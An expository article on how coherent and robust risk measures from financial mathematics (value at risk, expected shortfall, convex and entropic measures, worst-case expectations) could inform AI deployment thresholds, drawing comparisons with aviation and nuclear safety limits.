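# Coherent and robust risk measures for AI deployment thresholds

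## What is a deployment threshold, and why is it hard to apply when risk estimates disagree?

A deployment threshold is a limit on the risk of harm that a developer or regulator will accept before an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes into use. Someone estimates how likely the system is to cause a given harm and compares the estimate with the limit. Depending on the result, the developer releases the system, adds safeguards and estimates again, or holds the system back. Aviation and nuclear engineers have used such limits for decades, but they are new for AI, where the risk estimates are much weaker.

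When people's estimates of the same risk differ widely, a single limit can give different answers depending on whose estimate is used. Three bodies of theory are relevant to this problem. Financial mathematicians study risk measures, which are rules that turn an uncertain loss into one number. A *coherent* risk measure satisfies four consistency conditions, and a *robust* one still gives usable answers when the probabilities behind it are somewhat wrong. Decision theorists study how to choose when nobody knows the right probabilities. Statisticians study how to combine experts' opinions.

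### Three kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was the first full treatment of risk limits for AI, which scholars had previously mentioned only in passing. It covers "frontier" systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. It defines risk as the likelihood of a harm together with its severity, and a *risk threshold* as a stated limit on the two. Its template is a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

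Because a risk threshold covers both likelihood and severity, it is often a curve, with a lower permitted probability for a larger harm. For example, a Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues cite allows a yearly probability of $10^{-5}/N^2$ for an accident that kills $10 \times N$ people, which is one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in ten million for a hundred. An accident with ten times the deaths has to be a hundred times rarer, so the expected number of deaths at the limit falls tenfold. A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would have divided by $N$. By choosing a steeper curve, the Dutch regulator treated one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths.

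Most AI rules use something easier to measure than risk. A *compute threshold* is a limit set on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations as having "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their providers. A US executive order, since revoked, required reporting above $10^{26}$. Anyone with the training records can check the amount of computation, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But it is a very rough guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

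A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards, such as the ability to give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers can test for abilities, and abilities track danger better than computation does. But danger also depends on how many people would want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Only a risk threshold refers directly to harm, and it is the hardest of the three to apply because someone has to estimate the probability of that harm.

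Koessler and colleagues list reasons to distrust that probability. Past incidents are few, so evaluators rely on modelling and expert judgement. The harms that matter most are rare and severe, or of kinds nobody has thought of yet. Researchers do not understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on hostile groups and society's weak points. Finally, a company that must stay under a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

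They therefore advise companies to set risk thresholds, use them to work out where the capability thresholds belong, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Until estimates improve, a risk estimate may also directly "inform" a release decision but should not "determine" it. For example, crossing a risk threshold might require the company to notify its board or run more tests.

Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* and found that developers still mostly use capability thresholds to define what is acceptable. These thresholds capture whether a harm could occur but often neglect the outside conditions that make it likely or unlikely. Where developers do discuss risk, many discuss *marginal* risk, the amount that a new system adds to a baseline, but they disagree about the baseline. Some use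 the world before such systems existed, while others use their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to add a little risk to whatever came before, the total can grow substantially without any single release crossing a threshold.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries already use risk thresholds and trust the numbers enough to base safety decisions on them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on showing that aircraft systems are safe enough. The guidance sorts failures by severity and sets a permitted probability for each class. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may have an average probability on the order of one in 100,000 per flight hour. The figure is one in ten million for a failure that could kill a small number of people on board,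 and one in a billion for a catastrophic failure, which means multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

That last figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. An aircraft with a hundred independent conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined probability of about one in ten million per flight hour. Any other field that adopts the "one in a billion" limit also has to adopt this way of counting.

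*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the handbook for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives two levels, 1 in 10,000 a year and 1 in a million a year, for the risk that an accident at a nuclear site kills a given person outside the fence. Writers on AI, including Koessler and colleagues, usually quote these figures "per plant-year", but in the handbook they cover all accidents at a site combined, so a site with several facilities gets no larger allowance.

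Above the upper level, the risk is in principle unacceptable. Between the two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Below the lower level, inspectors need not press for more, but the operator must still by law make reasonable improvements. For accidents that kill a hundred people or more, the upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower level is 1 in ten million a year.

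The individual limits look stable for now. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition, keeps both numbers and renames the lower one. ONR (2026) said in the accompanying consultation paper that it planned to publish the final text by the end of the year, and to update the risk framework once a government expert panel had reported on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

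Neither regulator relies on the calculation alone. The FAA warns that a purely quantitative analysis is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently improbable, because the analysis is itself uncertain. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. ONR tells inspectors to treat the targets as approximate, to avoid arguments about refining the data to lower an estimate slightly, and to take a pessimistic view of any estimate that only just meets a target. Both regulators have long records of how pumps, valves and hydraulic lines fail, while AI evaluators have no comparable record.

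The levels also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. These levels can't be derived from a theorem. Regulators have mostly set them by copying other regulators, by looking at risks that people already accept, such as driving, or, more rarely, by weighing costs against benefits.

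### States, losses and probabilities

A *state of the world*, written $\omega$, is one complete way that things could turn out after release. A *loss* $X$ assigns to each state a number $X(\omega)$ for the harm in that state, and a larger number is worse. The harm can be measured in deaths, dollars or anything else people can count. A *probability distribution* $P$ gives each state a probability, and the probabilities add up to one.

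Take an invented case with three states and a loss in deaths:

| State | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 98.9% | 0 |
| Contained incident | 1% | 10 |
| Severe incident | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The *expectation* of the loss is its average over the states, with each state weighted by its probability:

$$E_P[X] = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\,X(\omega).$$

The expected number of deaths here is $0.01 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 1{,}000 = 1.1$. The severe incident accounts for almost all of that, even though it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

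A *quantile* answers a different question: how large a loss covers a given share of the probability? For a level $u$ between 0 and 1,

$$q_u(X) = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge u\}.$$

In the table, the 99.9% quantile is 10, because the loss is 10 or less with probability 99.9%. If the severe incident killed a million people instead of a thousand, the quantile would still be 10, but the expectation would rise from 1.1 to about 1,000. Since two reasonable summaries of the same loss can differ this much, a limit on "the risk" is ambiguous unless we know which summary it applies to.

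Often the only question is whether a specified harm occurs. In that case, let $X = 1$ in the states where it does and $X = 0$ in the others. Then $E_P[X]$ is the probability of the harm, and a 1% limit on that probability is a limit of 0.01 on the expected loss.

### Known chances and unknown ones

All of this takes $P$ as given, which is reasonable for roulette. Nobody knows where the ball will land, but anyone can calculate the chance of each number, and watching the wheel for another year would not make the next spin easier to predict. With a new AI system, people are also unsure about the probabilities themselves. Decision theorists often reserve the word "risk" for uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are known, and call uncertainty about which probabilities are right *ambiguity*.

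*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes a closely related distinction between randomness, which study cannot remove, and lack of knowledge, which study can reduce. It also shows how an evaluator might report that lack of knowledge. An evaluator content with a single figure might give a model a 40% chance of producing inaccurate information, while one who wants to admit ignorance might put the chance between 25% and 50%. This range means the evaluator believes that inaccurate information is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and no more likely than heads in one toss.

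Near a threshold, it matters whether a risk estimate is a single number or a range. If the limit is 1% and the estimate is 0.9%, the system passes. If the evaluator can say only that the risk is somewhere between 0.2% and 3%, the limit alone does not settle the case, because plausible values lie on both sides of it. Under ONR's draft principles, nuclear inspectors who face uncertain knowledge of a risk may concentrate on the hazard, meaning how bad things could get, and put less weight on how likely it is.

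### Three evaluators and one limit

For example, a developer wants to release a system, and the regulator has set a 1% limit on the probability that the system causes a specified severe harm within a year. Three evaluators estimate this probability at 0.1%, 0.5% and 2%.

Some of these disagreements are spurious because the evaluators have answered different questions. One may have counted only harm that follows directly from the system's use, another may have included less direct effects, and a third may have measured from a different baseline. The choice of which harms to count together can alone change a limit by a factor of three. Koessler and colleagues recount that US regulators once required rocket launches to keep the risks from debris, toxic release and blast each under 30 in a million, then replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together,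 which is about the same overall. In the example, the three evaluators consider the same harm over the same year and use the same baseline, but their estimates still differ by a factor of twenty.

The average of their figures is

$$\frac{0.1\% + 0.5\% + 2\%}{3} \approx 0.87\%,$$

which is under the limit, so the system passes. The highest figure is 2%, which is twice the limit, so on that figure it fails. Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake, and no evaluator has to be acting in bad faith.

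Existing practice does not settle the question either. An average of 0.87% against a limit of 1% is close to the case where ONR's inspectors take a pessimistic view. If the third evaluator had said 2.4% instead of 2%, the average would have reached the limit exactly. The FAA, by contrast, may accept a calculated probability of up to three times its limit as still "on the order of" one in a billion, and with that latitude even 2% would pass. The comparison is loose, since the FAA's allowance is for noise in calculations about extremely rare failures and comes with other engineering evidence, but it shows two safety regulators leaning in opposite directions when an estimate is near the limit.

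We can also compare the AI system with a machine known from millions of trials to have a 0.87% chance of causing the same harm. The average risk is the same for both, but one of the three evaluators thinks the AI system is more than twice as dangerous as the machine, and could be right. Whether this should count against the system depends on how we treat ambiguity, which the average does not capture.

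More evaluators would not necessarily help. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require companies to use more assessors, more diverse assessors and outside assessors to guard against conveniently low estimates. This is a sensible protection against bias, but it also produces several estimates instead of one.

Someone therefore has to decide whether to combine 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% by taking the average, the maximum or something in between, and what would justify trusting one evaluator more than another. They also have to decide how cautious to be about the remaining doubt, for instance by requiring a margin below the limit, as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. That means weighing the risk of releasing dangerous systems against the risk of holding back safe ones.

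## Which uncertain losses are acceptable, and what makes a risk measure coherent?

Any deployment threshold divides uncertain losses into those the regulator will accept and those it will not. The threshold can be a single number such as 1%, a curve such as the Dutch nuclear one, or a long list of conditions. Suppose for now that everyone, including the three evaluators, agrees on the probabilities $P$. The regulator still has to decide which losses to accept, and some natural ways of deciding have consequences that few regulators would want.

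The *acceptance set*, written $\mathcal{A}$, is the set of uncertain losses that a decision-maker or regulator will accept. Farkas, Koch-Medina and Munari (2012), in *Beyond cash-additive risk measures*, require only that the set contains some losses but not all of them, and that if it contains $X$, it also contains every loss that is no larger than $X$ in every state. A 1% limit on the probability of harm gives the set of all $X$ with $P(X > 0) \le 1\%$. A limit of one expected death gives the set of all $X$ with $E_P[X] \le 1$.

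Even these modest conditions rule out a regulation that limits only the variance of the harm, which measures how spread out an uncertain number is. Under such a limit, a system certain to kill a thousand people would pass because its variance is zero, while a system with an even chance of killing one person or nobody could fail. Hamel (2018), in *Monetary Measures of Risk*, rejects variance as a measure of financial risk partly for this reason.

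### From an acceptance set to a number and back

With an acceptance set alone, a regulator can answer only yes or no. To say how far a loss is from being acceptable, we can look for the smallest amount by which it must fall:

$$\rho(X) = \inf\{m : X - m \in \mathcal{A}\}.$$

Here $X - m$ is the loss after subtracting $m$ in every state, and "inf" means the lowest such $m$, or the value that such $m$ approach if there is no lowest one. A positive $\rho(X)$ is a shortfall, and a negative one is room to spare.

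In the earlier example, there is a 1% chance of an incident that kills 10 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 1.1, so under a limit of one expected death, $\rho(X) = 0.1$. Under a 1% limit on the probability of any deaths, $\rho(X) = 10$. The probability of any deaths is 1.1%, and it stays at 1.1% if the reduction is fewer than ten deaths. With a reduction of ten, only the severe incident still causes deaths, and the probability falls to 0.1%.

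Mathematicians developed this theory for banks, where $m$ is capital, the money a bank sets aside to absorb losses. Most mathematicians write $X$ for a gain and add capital to it. If we replace each gain with a loss of the opposite sign, their $X + m$ becomes $X - m$ and the inequalities reverse.

We can also start from a risk measure and recover an acceptance set, by accepting every loss with $\rho(X) \le 0$. If we then compute the smallest reduction that this set requires, we get the original risk measure back:

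$$\inf\{m : \rho(X - m) \le 0\} = \inf\{m : \rho(X) - m \le 0\} = \rho(X).$$

The first step assumes that cutting the loss by $m$ in every state cuts the risk by exactly $m$. Hamel points out that the match between sets and measures depends almost entirely on this property.

Deriving a risk measure from a set of acceptable losses, then recovering the set from the measure, can add losses on the set's boundary. If a regulator demands *fewer* than one expected death, a loss $X$ with exactly one is unacceptable, but any reduction, however small, makes it acceptable, so $\rho(X) = 0$ and the recovered set includes $X$. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) shows that the set is recovered unchanged exactly when it already contains every loss that an arbitrarily small reduction would make acceptable.

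### Four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. For losses $X$ and $Y$, they are:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $X \le Y$ in every state, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$ |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(X + m) = \rho(X) + m$ for every constant $m$ |
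| Subadditivity | $\rho(X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$ |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\lambda X) = \lambda\,\rho(X)$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$ |

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, explain the axioms with an imaginary Robot Certification Agency. Before an owner may deploy a robot, the agency demands a deposit $\rho(X)$ that satisfies it that the owner can cover the costs $X$. Monotonicity means that if one self-driving car costs less than another in both sun and rain, the agency should not demand a larger deposit for it. Translation invariance means that if the owner will also owe a fixed fee whatever happens, the deposit should rise by the amount of the fee. Positive homogeneity means that the deposit should scale with the units, so its value in cents should be a hundred times its value in dollars.

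Majumdar and Pavone suggest justifying subadditivity on the grounds that one robot can hedge against another's failure. A simpler reason, which does not depend on robots helping each other, is that if one deposit is enough for the first robot and another is enough for the second, the two deposits together ought to be enough for both.

Each axiom corresponds to a feature of the acceptance set. Monotonicity was a condition on the set from the start, and translation invariance follows from defining $\rho$ as a reduction. The other two depend on the set's shape. A set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members, and it is a *cone* if it contains every positive multiple of its members. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, prove the link for convex sets in a few lines. Suppose $X - a$ and $Y - b$ are both acceptable. In a convex set,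 their average with weights $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$ is acceptable too, so the mixture $\lambda X + (1-\lambda)Y$ needs a reduction of at most $\lambda a + (1-\lambda) b$. Taking $a$ and $b$ as small as possible gives

$$\rho(\lambda X + (1-\lambda) Y) \le \lambda\,\rho(X) + (1-\lambda)\,\rho(Y).$$

A *convex risk measure* is a monotone, translation-invariant measure that satisfies this inequality. If a developer sends half its users to one model and half to another, and harm is proportional to use, the measured risk is at most the average of the risks of using each model for everyone.

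If the acceptance set is also a cone, the measure is positively homogeneous and therefore coherent. Subadditivity follows because $\rho(X+Y) = 2\rho(\tfrac12 X + \tfrac12 Y)$, which is at most $\rho(X) + \rho(Y)$. Föllmer and Weber note that any two of convexity, subadditivity and positive homogeneity imply the third.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the financial name for the quantile defined earlier, so $\mathrm{VaR}_u(X) = q_u(X)$. At $u = 99\%$, it is the level that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most 1%. *Expected shortfall* (ES) is the average loss in the worst $1-u$ of cases, which we get by averaging all the quantiles above $u$:

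$$\mathrm{ES}_u(X) = \frac{1}{1-u}\int_u^1 \mathrm{VaR}_v(X)\,dv.$$

In the example with two kinds of incident, the 99% VaR is 10. For the 99% ES, the worst 1% of cases consists of the severe incident, with probability 0.1%, and enough of the contained incident to fill the remaining 0.9%:

$$\frac{0.1\% \times 1{,}000 + 0.9\% \times 10}{1\%} = 109.$$

The average loss, given that the loss is at least 10, is 100. ES differs slightly because it counts only the worst 1% of outcomes, while incidents have a total probability of 1.1%. *Risk Measures* (He, Kou and Peng, 2022) defines the tail in a way that handles such jumps in the loss distribution.

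Unlike a quantile, ES depends on the size of the worst losses. If the severe incident killed a million people, ES would rise to about 100,000. This is the usual reason for preferring ES, and Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, chose it to replace VaR for market risk. But ES can stay almost the same when the worst loss becomes much larger and less likely. Suppose the severe incident killed a million people with a probability of one in a million, instead of a thousand people with a probability of one in a thousand. ES would be about 110, almost the same as before. He et al. construct a similar case, in which the largest loss grows without limit while ES stays constant. A regulator who considers the small chance of a million deaths worse needs a different measure or a second limit.

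### Two harms that pass separately and fail together

ES is coherent. VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity, and the failure matters for deployment thresholds because a limit on the probability of harm is a VaR limit. Requiring that a harm occur with probability at most 1% is the same as requiring that the 99% VaR of the loss be zero.

Suppose a system could cause two independent harms, each with a probability of 0.9%. Let $X$ be 1 if the first occurs and 0 otherwise, and define $Y$ in the same way for the second. Each harm passes the 1% limit. The probability that at least one occurs is

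$$1 - (1 - 0.009)^2 \approx 1.79\%,$$

so the system fails if the same limit applies to both harms together. In terms of VaR, $X$ and $Y$ each have a 99% VaR of 0, while their sum has a 99% VaR of 1. With ten such harms, the chance of at least one would be about 8.6%. Föllmer and Weber state the general case, which does not need independence: VaR fails for any two events that each stay within the limit but together exceed it.

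The chance that at least one of two harms occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a regulator who records a 0.9% chance for each knows that the combined chance is at most 1.8%. That upper bound is lost if the regulator records only that each harm passed. A developer could exploit this by dividing one broad category of harm into several narrow ones that each pass.

ES accounts for losses in the tail. The 99% ES of each harm is $0.9\%/1\% = 0.9$. For the two harms together it is about 1.01, well below 1.8, the sum of their separate values.

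He and colleagues think critics have made too much of VaR's failure. In one example from Artzner and colleagues, VaR penalises a diversified portfolio at the 95% level but favours it at 99%. He and colleagues also cite results that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail for most kinds of market loss, except those with extremely heavy tails. This is a reasonable defence of VaR for share prices, but a weaker one for a list of harms that either happen or don't. If the regulator tightens the limit from 1% to 0.5%, the two harms above fail separately, so they no longer show the inconsistency. But two harms with a 0.45% chance each would still pass separately and fail together, because the chance of at least one happening is 0.90%.

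### Setting limits for the parts

Regulators rarely assess all the risk from AI at once. One office may look at cyberattacks and another at biological weapons, and different developers release models at different times. If $\rho$ is subadditive and model $i$ must satisfy $\rho(X_i) \le c_i$, then

$$\rho(X_1 + \dots + X_n) \le \rho(X_1) + \dots + \rho(X_n) \le c_1 + \dots + c_n.$$

A regulator who wants the ES of the total harm to be at most 60 deaths can therefore give five models ES limits of 12 deaths each and check them separately. The regulator does not need to know how likely the models are to fail together. If all five share a flaw and fail in the same states, the ES of the total can reach 60 but cannot exceed it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) stresses this kind of shared failure, because many AI agents run on the same underlying model and adding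 more of them does not spread the risk.

The bound also implies that a regulator must fix a total limit and divide it among systems to control the gradual build-up of marginal risk that Ziosi and colleagues describe. Limiting each release separately is not enough, because the sum of the limits grows with every release. A new system's share has to come from existing systems' shares or from a reserve held back in advance.

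The guarantee holds only if the harms are additive and the risk estimates are accurate. If one model finds software flaws and another turns them into attacks, the two together may do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone, in which case $X + Y$ is not the loss the regulator cares about. He and colleagues point out that if evaluators underestimate $\rho(X)$ and $\rho(Y)$, the sum of their estimates may be lower than the true risk of the total.

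He and colleagues also dispute Artzner and colleagues' rationale for the axiom, that a merger creates no extra risk. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 because of losses in its Singapore unit, and would have survived had that unit been a separate company. But making a unit a separate company mainly limits the owners' losses and leaves creditors with the rest. A regulator concerned with total harm has to count both, so this objection is stronger for a bank's own risk management than for a public safety limit.

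Even when the bound is valid, it can be far too high. He and colleagues give an example of two offsetting stock options that require standard deposits totaling about \$20, although together they cannot lose more than \$5. Similarly, if two harms can never happen in the same state, separate limits would exclude systems that a joint assessment would accept.

### When the risk grows faster than the harm

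Positive homogeneity has drawn the most criticism, including from mathematicians who accept the other axioms. It makes the acceptance set a cone, so an acceptable loss remains acceptable when we multiply it by a million. Föllmer and Weber call this "questionable" in finance, where a bank may be able to sell a small holding easily but not a huge one.

A limit on probability alone ignores the size of the harm. If $X$ counts deaths and the regulator requires only $P(X > 0) \le 1\%$, a system with a 0.9% chance of killing ten people passes, and so does one with a 0.9% chance of killing ten million. A positive limit on ES, such as 60 deaths, avoids this extreme because any system that can cause harm within its worst 1% of cases fails once the harm is large enough. But ES still counts harm in strict proportion to its size, so an incident that kills a thousand people counts exactly ten times as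 much as an equally likely one that kills a hundred.

The Dutch nuclear rule does not satisfy proportionality. For a plant with only one possible accident, the rule is equivalent to limiting the expected *square* of the deaths to 0.001. An accident that kills $10N$ people with probability $p$ has an expected square of $100N^2p$, which is at most 0.001 exactly when $p \le 10^{-5}/N^2$.

Föllmer and Schied study acceptance sets of this kind, in which a regulator applies an increasing convex function to the loss and then limits the expected value of the result. The resulting risk measures are convex but generally not positively homogeneous. Suppose a plant has a yearly chance of one in 100,000 of killing ten people, which puts it exactly at the limit, so $\rho(X) = 0$. If the deaths double to twenty at the same probability, positive homogeneity would keep the risk at zero, but here the loss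 must fall by ten deaths to become acceptable, so $\rho(2X) = 10$.

Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, and the mathematician David Heath also proposed convex measures, independently of Föllmer and Schied. A standard example is the entropic risk measure,

$$\rho(X) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log E_P\!\left[e^{\beta X}\right],$$

where a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on large losses. With $\beta = 1$, a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death has a risk of about 0.0017. The same chance of ten deaths has a risk of about 3.1, which is more than 1,800 times as high. Nothing in the axioms determines $\beta$. Someone has to decide how much worse a large accident is than several small ones.

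The argument from units is not enough to justify homogeneity. Counting deaths in thousands and killing a thousand times as many people both multiply $X$ by a constant, but only the second changes the harm. A regulator can account for the change of units by adjusting $\beta$.

A convex risk measure that is not positively homogeneous cannot be subadditive, because convexity and subadditivity together imply positive homogeneity. The risk of a combined loss can therefore exceed the sum of the individual risks. In the nuclear example, two identical plants that always fail together are each acceptable, but their combined loss is $2X$, which has a risk of 10. The same could be true of AI systems built on one model.

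Convexity still gives the regulator a weaker bound:

$$\rho(X + Y) \le \tfrac12\rho(2X) + \tfrac12\rho(2Y).$$

The regulator can assess each of $n$ systems as if it caused $n$ times the harm, then average the results. For the two plants, this means doubling the harm from each, and the average is 10, which is exactly right. But the regulator must know how many systems to allow for, whereas with a subadditive measure it only has to add up the limits.

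### What could capital mean for AI harm?

For a bank, $\rho(X)$ is the amount of money to raise. Majumdar and Pavone keep this meaning for robots by assuming every cost is monetary. According to He and colleagues, translation invariance is valid only when the measure has a physical meaning, as it does for a deposit. If $X$ counts deaths or stolen medical records, it is much less clear what anyone could add in place of money.

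One candidate is mitigation. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, explain that safeguards differ from capital because they do not remove a fixed amount of harm from every state. Human review stops some fraction of harmful actions, the ability to undo an action reduces the damage proportionally, and a kill switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time. A bank can also use a dollar of capital against any loss, whereas a developer cannot use spare review capacity to undo actions. Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace $X - m$ with $X(m)$, the loss that remains under a mitigation plan $m$, and replace the single number $\rho(X)$ with the set of plans that make the loss acceptable.

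*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes "AI safety buffers", an attempt to stay closer to banking. One of its measures of how much a system could affect is training compute multiplied by scores for autonomy and reach, modelled on how bank regulators weight assets by risk. This product might help a regulator decide which systems need stronger safeguards, but it is not an amount of harm, so we cannot subtract it from a loss. The autonomy score is also relative to the most autonomous system seen so far, so an older system's score falls when a more autonomous one appears, even though the older system is no safer.

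Insurance works better for some harms. If a system helps criminals steal money, a fund that repays the victims reduces their loss dollar for dollar. But the fund must still be able to pay. Farkas and colleagues study reserves held in assets that may default, and show that converting everything into units of the reserve does not always let the usual theory handle them. An insurer that covers many users of one model could face all their claims at once and run out of money.

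Money cannot undo some harms, such as a death or the spread of a stolen dataset. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if a system would otherwise exceed a limit on irreversible harm, no budget for detecting and reversing bad actions can bring it within that limit. Their proof makes the strong assumption that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action before it happens. If they can stop it, review becomes a form of prevention.

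The acceptance set still works in these cases because its two conditions do not mention capital. Suppose the regulator limits the 99% ES to 60 deaths, and the developer of the system with two kinds of incident offers three plans:

| Plan | Contained incident | Severe incident | 99% ES | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1% chance, 10 deaths | 0.1% chance, 1,000 deaths | 109 | No |
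| Perfect emergency response to contained incidents | 1% chance, no deaths | 0.1% chance, 1,000 deaths | 100 | No |
| Prevention that halves both probabilities | 0.5% chance, 10 deaths | 0.05% chance, 1,000 deaths | 55 | Yes |

Spending on contained incidents cannot bring ES below 100, because the severe incident alone contributes 100. Promising to compensate families would not change any row. If prevention were impossible, no plan would be acceptable and the regulator would refuse the release. Farkas and colleagues allow for the same outcome in finance, where $\rho(X) = \infty$ means that no amount of capital in the chosen reserve makes the position acceptable.

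The regulator can also accept or reject losses that have no common unit. Nagaraj and Lee argue that any exchange rate between, say, a leaked customer record and a dollar hides a value judgement. The regulator can instead set separate limits for deaths and leaked records and require a system to meet both. Choosing the limits still requires a value judgement, but one that other people can see.

Extinction raises a different problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a risk assessment appears to be infinite. The expectation and ES would then be infinite whether the chance was one in ten or one in a trillion, so the regulator could not use them to compare systems. The paper suggests using the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which is also the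 basis of ONR's demand for further reductions between its two levels. This principle does not correspond to a fixed acceptance set, because the same loss may be acceptable at a plant that has no affordable way to reduce it and unacceptable at a plant that does. The regulator therefore has to know which alternatives were available.

For finite losses, $\rho(X)$ can be interpreted without reference to capital. If $\rho(0) = 0$, translation invariance gives $\rho(m) = m$ for a certain loss of $m$. A risk of 55 deaths then means that the regulator considers the uncertain loss as bad as 55 certain deaths, even though the expected number under the third plan is only 0.55. Hamel notes that many quantities outside finance have the same property, including the worst-case expectations that decision theorists use when they do not know the probabilities. Translation invariance is still a substantive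 claim under this interpretation, because it implies that ten additional certain deaths always add ten to the risk, whether the system would otherwise kill nobody or a million people.

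## Why is a coherent risk measure the same as a worst-case expectation?

The four axioms of coherence do not mention doubt about probabilities. Yet every coherent risk measure on finitely many states has the form

$$\rho(X) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[X],$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is some set of probability distributions. To find the risk, we compute the expected loss under each distribution in the set and keep the highest. Artzner and colleagues presented this as the "universality of scenario-based methods", and Delbaen (2000), in *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, extended it to infinitely many states.

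The theorem leaves open which distributions belong to the set. The set may have only one member, in which case the worst-case expectation is just the ordinary expectation under that distribution. A regulator who wants consistency therefore doesn't have to be cautious.

### Why any set of distributions gives a coherent measure

The easier direction is showing that a worst-case expectation is coherent. Let $\rho(X)$ be the highest expected loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions. If $X \le Y$ in every state, then the expectation of $X$ is no higher than that of $Y$ under each distribution, so $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$. Adding $m$ to the loss adds $m$ to every expectation, and multiplying the loss by $\lambda \ge 0$ multiplies every expectation by $\lambda$, so the maximum changes in the same way.

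For subadditivity, let $Q$ be the worst distribution for $X + Y$. Then

$$\rho(X+Y) = E_Q[X] + E_Q[Y] \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y),$$

because $E_Q[X]$ cannot exceed the highest expectation of $X$, and the same is true of $Y$. The two sides differ when no single distribution is worst for both losses.

### Why every coherent measure comes from such a set

The other direction is harder because we start with only the axioms and have to find the distributions. Suppose there are $n$ states, so a loss is a list of $n$ numbers, or a point in $n$-dimensional space. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of losses with $\rho(X) \le 0$. Losses can be negative. For example, if a regulator allows a risk of 60 deaths, $X$ passes exactly when $X - 60$ is in $\mathcal{A}$, and $X - 60$ is negative in every state where fewer than 60 people die.

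Coherence makes $\mathcal{A}$ a convex cone. Monotonicity means it also contains every loss that is zero or negative in all states. It includes its boundary because changing a loss by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state changes its risk by at most $\varepsilon$.

Now take any unacceptable loss $Z$. The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, guarantees that we can place a flat surface between a point and a convex set that includes its boundary but not the point. In two dimensions the surface is a line, and in three it is a plane. In symbols, there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a constant $c$ such that

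$$\sum_i w_i X_i \le c < \sum_i w_i Z_i \quad \text{for every } X \in \mathcal{A}.$$

These weights could be any numbers so far. The properties of $\mathcal{A}$ turn them into probabilities:

1. We can replace $c$ with zero. The zero loss is acceptable, so $c \ge 0$. If some acceptable loss had a positive weighted sum, a large enough multiple of it would have a sum above $c$. But that multiple is also acceptable, because $\mathcal{A}$ is a cone, so this is impossible.
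2. No weight is negative. A loss of $-1$ in state $i$ and zero elsewhere is acceptable. Its weighted sum is $-w_i$, which therefore cannot be positive.
3. The weights are not all zero, because the weighted sum for $Z$ is positive. We can divide them by their total so that they add up to one.

The result is a distribution $Q$ under which every acceptable loss has an expectation of at most zero, while $Z$ has a positive one. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of *all* distributions that give every acceptable loss an expectation of at most zero. We have just shown that each unacceptable loss fails under at least one of them, so a loss is acceptable exactly when it passes under all of them. Translation invariance then gives the theorem:

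$$\rho(X) = \min\{m : X - m \in \mathcal{A}\} = \min\{m : E_Q[X] \le m \text{ for all } Q \in \mathcal{Q}\} = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[X].$$

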